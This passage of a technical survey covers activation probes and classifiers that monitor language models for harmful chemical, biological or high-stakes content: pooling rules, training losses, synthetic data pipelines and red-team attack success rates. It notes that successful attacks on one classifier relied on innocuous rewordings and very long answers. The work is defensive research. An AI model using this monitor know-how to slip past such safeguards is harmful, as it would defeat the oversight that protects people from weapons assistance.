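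On one set of biological attacks, rolling-window attention scored between 93% and 97%, close to the best probe or better than all others, depending on the model. On a collection of biology conversations, it scored 19.6% with Llama 3.1, compared with 53.5% for a probe that uses a simple softmax and 68.3% for He and colleagues' own method. They argue that probes that use a maximum or softmax rely on a few high-scoring tokens, which leads to false alarms when harmless experts use the same technical terms as attackers.

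Their method averages token scores within windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest-scoring windows. It also penalises uneven scores on harmless training inputs. Like the rule that requires alarms at two or more positions, this reduces the influence of a single spike. The method favours a sustained stretch of suspicious text, but a single passage can provide all the evidence because the windows overlap, and eight windows that start one token apart cover only 23 tokens.

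The exchanges about biological and chemical weapons average about 3,000 tokens, so this test does not show how the methods compare at a million tokens. The new method still had trouble with longer harmless conversations full of technical terms. On more general high-stakes conversations, which average about 300 tokens, it often did worse than simpler probes.

*Speculative Probing* (2026) uses MultiMax as a baseline, but the best pooling rule for shorter texts varies between tasks. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested probes that detect factual errors in answers, using three models and two answer lengths. Max pooling had the highest average AUC in all six combinations. For the two larger models, however, only 69 and 35 of the longer training answers contained errors.

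*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) ranked the methods differently on texts of up to 512 tokens. Using only the last token gave an average AUC of 95.2%, compared with 88.5% for the maximum across tokens and 85.3% for the mean. The last token works well if the language model has already gathered the relevant information there.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling predicted the verdicts of guardrail models less well than mean pooling. Giving the rarer harmful class more weight in training helped substantially, but attention pooling still did much worse on long answers. An attention probe has to learn both which tokens to use and how to score them, and a training set with few harmful examples has little evidence for either.

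## Training probes from few positives and whole-conversation labels

Cunningham and colleagues built activation probes that detect when Anthropic's Claude models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each training example is an exchange between a user and the model, with one label for the whole exchange and no indication of which tokens made it harmful. The probes have to stop an answer while the model is still writing it, so they need a usable score at every token, whereas multiple-instance learning usually needs only one score per finished document.

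### A loss that follows the highest scores

The probe applies one linear map to every token. If ψ(t) is the list of activations at token t, from all layers of the model, the token's score is

z(t) = w·ψ(t) + b

The probe converts this score into a probability that the exchange is harmful, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so a score of 0 means 50%. Training differs from ordinary logistic regression in two ways. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores of each token and the 15 before it:

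z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − 15)] / 16

A single token with a score of 12 among fifteen with −4 gives an average of −3, so an isolated spike does not make the probe predict harm. Sixteen consecutive tokens with a score of 4 average 4. A shorter passage loses some of its signal. For example, if eight tokens at 4 are surrounded by tokens at −4, no sixteen-token average exceeds 0.

The second change is to the loss. Let ℓ(t) be the usual logistic loss at token t, which is large if z̄(t) disagrees with the label of the exchange. The total loss is a weighted sum:

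loss = a(1)·ℓ(1) + … + a(n)·ℓ(n), with a(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / [exp(z̄(1)/τ) + … + exp(z̄(n)/τ)]

Here n is the number of averaged scores. The temperature τ, which is 1 in their probes, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. The table shows the effect on an exchange with 1,000 averaged scores, where ten scores equal 4 and the rest equal −4.

| | Equal weights | Softmax weights |
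|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight on the ten high scores | 1% | 97% |
| Loss if the exchange is harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Loss if the exchange is harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |

If all 1,000 positions in a harmful exchange have equal weight, a probe that correctly flags only the ten harmful ones still has a high loss, because the other 990 are also labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues describe two exchanges with the same harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. An equally weighted loss pushes the predicted probability towards 50% throughout the opening. With softmax weights, positions with low scores add little to the loss, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless in both exchanges. In a harmless exchange, the softmax puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm, which suits a filter that stops the answer at the first flag.

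The weights depend on the probe's own scores, which are uninformative at first. If the scores start out about equal, the weights do too, and the probe has to learn something from a nearly even average over all tokens before it can give more weight to the right ones.

Softmax weights reduce dilution during training but do not eliminate it. The ten high scores would have 23% of the weight among 100,000 positions and 3% among a million. But when the trained probe monitors a conversation, it compares each running score with a cut-off, so harmless text elsewhere does not dilute the score. The running score is an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

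### Ablations and separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. No classifier had been trained on any exchanges from these people. The researchers cut each exchange to at most 20,000 tokens and set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They measured how often an attack obtained a harmful answer without triggering a flag.

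The full method had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Probes trained with neither averaging nor softmax weights did worst. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. Windows of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. Probes that read only some of the layers did consistently worse than those that read all of them.

The softmax loss also did better than a loss from Sharma and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers*, which uses the highest probability so far as the prediction at each token. This running maximum matches how the filter works, since the filter cannot take back a decision to stop. But only the highest-scoring token receives a gradient, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues started with separate predictions for each token and gradually shifted to the running maximum. The softmax loss with averaging beat this version too.

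The probe was more robust than a separate classifier fine-tuned from a small internal model, and almost as robust as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, and choosing its cut-off using general chats does not prevent this.

Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's gave better results than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

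It is less clear that adding a probe makes the whole system more robust. Testers of the final system, which combines a probe with a Haiku classifier, found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the previous system, which used two separate classifiers. At that rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The roughly eightfold saving in computation is much clearer.

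Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not help. They do not give a learning curve, so we can't tell whether far fewer exchanges would have worked as well.

### Harmful examples written by a language model

These exchanges came from a method that Sharma and colleagues developed to produce harmful examples in bulk.

1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of restricted and permitted kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, it restricts the purification of certain chemicals and permits explanations of school-level topics.
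2. A language model without harmlessness training writes requests and answers for each kind of content. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Language models rewrite the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known tricks for getting past safeguards. A model also invents new attacks.
4. The developers add a pool of ordinary harmless text.

The number of positives then depends on computing power rather than on how many attacks the developer has seen. The developer can also choose any ratio of harmful to harmless examples for training.

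Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and recall at a fixed false positive rate generally rose with the amount of synthetic training data and the number of rewriting methods. The linear probe, however, did not improve when trained on more than a quarter of its data. Fine-tuning a language model can adjust far more weights, which may be why it can benefit from more examples.

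Sharma and colleagues also tested the classifiers on 5,681 attacks disguised in ways absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. All the attacks were attempts to get answers to the same ten questions about chemical weapons, so the test covers new disguises better than new subjects.

A classifier trained on synthetic examples may not recognise real attacks. If the constitution leaves out a kind of harm, more examples of other kinds may not help. The model that writes the examples may also phrase things in ways that real attackers don't. When 405 people were invited to try to get past an early version, the most successful reports relied mainly on innocuous rewordings and very long answers rather than well-known tricks.

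Synthetic harmless examples have the same limitation. The early version refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, partly because the developers had prioritised robustness. A later version for chemical weapons added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. By then, the researchers had greatly expanded the list of permitted content, but they had also changed the cut-offs and the rewriting methods, so the effect of the longer list alone is unknown.

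### From synthetic training to real conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) measures how well probes trained on synthetic text work on other data. The probes detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short training examples in four languages, about half of them involving high-stakes situations. The probes read activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

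The researchers tested them on six datasets, including medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, social media posts and records of tool use. Four contain text from people or conversations with them, one is fully synthetic, and one contains prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases and balanced the classes, which makes the test easier than real monitoring.

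They compared six aggregation rules. In the table, s(t) is the linear score of token t.

| Rule | Score for the conversation | Result on the new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all s(t) | among the best three |
| Softmax | mean weighted by exp(s(t)/5) | among the best three, slightly ahead on the final test |
| Attention | mean weighted by a second learned score | among the best three, ahead during development |
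| Maximum | highest s(t) | weaker, except on doctor–patient dialogues |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over 40 consecutive tokens | weaker, except on doctor–patient dialogues |
| Last token | s(t) at the last token | consistently poor |

The mean did well on these conversations, which have at most about 4,000 tokens, although it missed almost every long attack on Gemini. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its text. Dilution still occurred in some hand-written examples, where a high-stakes request got a lower score when it followed a harmless one. The attention probe also misjudged a message about a signal jammer. It gave the word "jammer" a high score but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes".

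The attention probe had an average AUC of 91.6%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's flags would be correct. It is unclear how far the probe's AUC is below that of the best language model, Llama 3.3 with written instructions, because the paper lists that model's average as both 92.9% and 97.0%. On social media posts about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models, and the researchers do not know why.

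Some errors came from the synthetic data. GPT-4o's first examples relied too much on words that gave away the label, so the researchers removed the examples with the most revealing words. The final probe still reacted to such words. It classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the question mentioned an "emergency exit", and wording such as "minor wound" could lower the score of a serious case.

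### How accuracy grows with the number of examples

For the first of two learning curves, McKenzie and colleagues varied the number of synthetic examples. The mean probe was best when examples were few, but the softmax and attention probes overtook it once they had enough. A likely reason is that the softmax probe's own scores determine which tokens count, and those scores are unreliable when there is little training data. The number of weights cannot explain the difference between the softmax and mean probes, because both have 8,192. The probes needed about as many examples as a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters, and fewer than one with 8 billion.

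For the second curve, the researchers continued training the probes on examples from the datasets they would later monitor. As few as 32 examples, half of them high-stakes, improved the average AUC. With more examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 given written instructions. Even with 256 real examples, probes first trained on synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. Synthetic data therefore seem to work best as a starting point that a few real positives can correct. The researchers did not fine-tune the language models on the same real examples, so it is unknown whether those models would have improved as much.

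Neither curve covers ten positives among thousands of negatives, which is closer to what Tyagi and Heimersheim studied. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested scarce data, class imbalance and wrong labels separately on 113 classification tasks. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's activations at the last token of each text.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes need fewer labels when they use features from a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of living rooms. The probes were trained on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. Such a probe has far fewer weights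 than one that uses the whole vector, and its inputs are more meaningful, so it might need fewer examples.

| Difficulty | Range tested | Effect of the sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no meaningful average gain at any size |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive | no meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | on average worse than logistic regression on the full activations |

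For the first two rows, the researchers chose the most promising method on validation data, once with sparse probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the winners on test data. At the smallest sizes, most methods had a perfect validation score, so a developer with only a few positives cannot rely on validation to choose between probe designs.

Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random, which does not reproduce the difficulty of whole-conversation labels. Copying a conversation's label to each of its tokens labels harmless tokens as harmful, and these errors cluster in harmful conversations. The study's most imbalanced training sets had 5% positives, which would be 50 positives in a set of 1,000.

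Sparse features looked more useful when the researchers took each feature's maximum over all tokens. Probes using these maximums beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.2% for sparse probes that used only the last token. But the share fell to 8.7% when both kinds of probe could use either the last token or a method that combined tokens (attention, for the ordinary probes). So much of the features' apparent advantage came from reading more than one token.

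*Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and test data similar to the training data. The objection applies only partly to Kantamneni and colleagues, who flipped up to half the labels and tested eight tasks with altered inputs. A feature for "living room" separated English sentences almost perfectly, but its AUC fell to 64% on French ones. Ordinary logistic regression was often more robust to such changes.

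Ordinary probes can also learn accidental cues. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. A logistic regression probe trained on the last token responded most strongly to punctuation. With only a few positives, a developer would be unlikely to notice such a cue.

### What the monitored model has already learned

The lower bounds for fully connected and locally connected networks assume a learner that starts with no knowledge of the pattern. A probe starts from the activations of a language model trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. If those activations already separate harmful from harmless inputs, the probe needs the labels only to find the direction that separates them.

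The number of training examples a probe needs can depend heavily on how far apart the classes are. Suppose the activations of harmful and harmless inputs form two clouds in 8,192 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses the direction from the average harmless example to the average harmful one. With 16 training examples of each class, it classifies about 93% of new inputs correctly if the centres of the clouds are 10 apart, but only 60% if they are 4 apart. At a distance of 4, a probe with the same number of weights would need about 2,600 examples in total to reach 93%, or 80 times as many.

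McKenzie and colleagues' results support this explanation. They trained a classifier based on word frequencies on the same synthetic examples as the attention probe, and it did far worse on the new datasets. With the same training data, the average AUC of attention probes was higher on larger models, at 88.7% with 8 billion parameters, 91.3% with 27 billion and 91.6% with 70 billion. Wu and Wei's curves are more direct evidence about labels, since their truth probe needed far fewer labels on a large model than on a small one.

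A probe has few weights compared with a language model, but not necessarily compared with its training set. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the compute for a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B from 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, which would mean about 188,000 weights and 377,000 operations per token. McKenzie and colleagues list the same model with 62 layers of 5,376 numbers, which would mean about 333,000 weights and 667,000 operations per token. Either amount of compute is negligible next to what a separate classifier needs. Reading all layers improved accuracy despite the extra weights, presumably because different layers contain different information.

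Pretraining also lets a probe that reads a single token's activations use distant context, because those activations already reflect earlier text. If a request on page 50 of a document is for a login script for the hospital named on page 3, the activations at the request may reflect that connection. A linear probe can then detect it, although a convolutional filter that reads 40 words at a time could not. The activations may also reflect that a demand is part of a quotation. Whether they do depends on what the language model has learned to carry forward, and the probe cannot recover information missing from the activations.

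For the same reason, a high score at a token does not show that the harmful text is at that token. The probe may respond to a word that follows the request, or to the point where the model has combined several earlier passages. To find the harmful passage, reviewers would need a further test, such as removing a passage and checking whether the score falls.

The probe's weight sharing is equally limited, because the same words can produce different activations after different text. A developer who moves a passage to create a new training example therefore has to rerun the language model on the edited document, since the stored activations would still reflect the old context. Rerunning the model need not slow training much. Cunningham and colleagues found that recomputing activations during training was faster than saving and reloading them, and that they could train several probes at once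 on each fresh batch.
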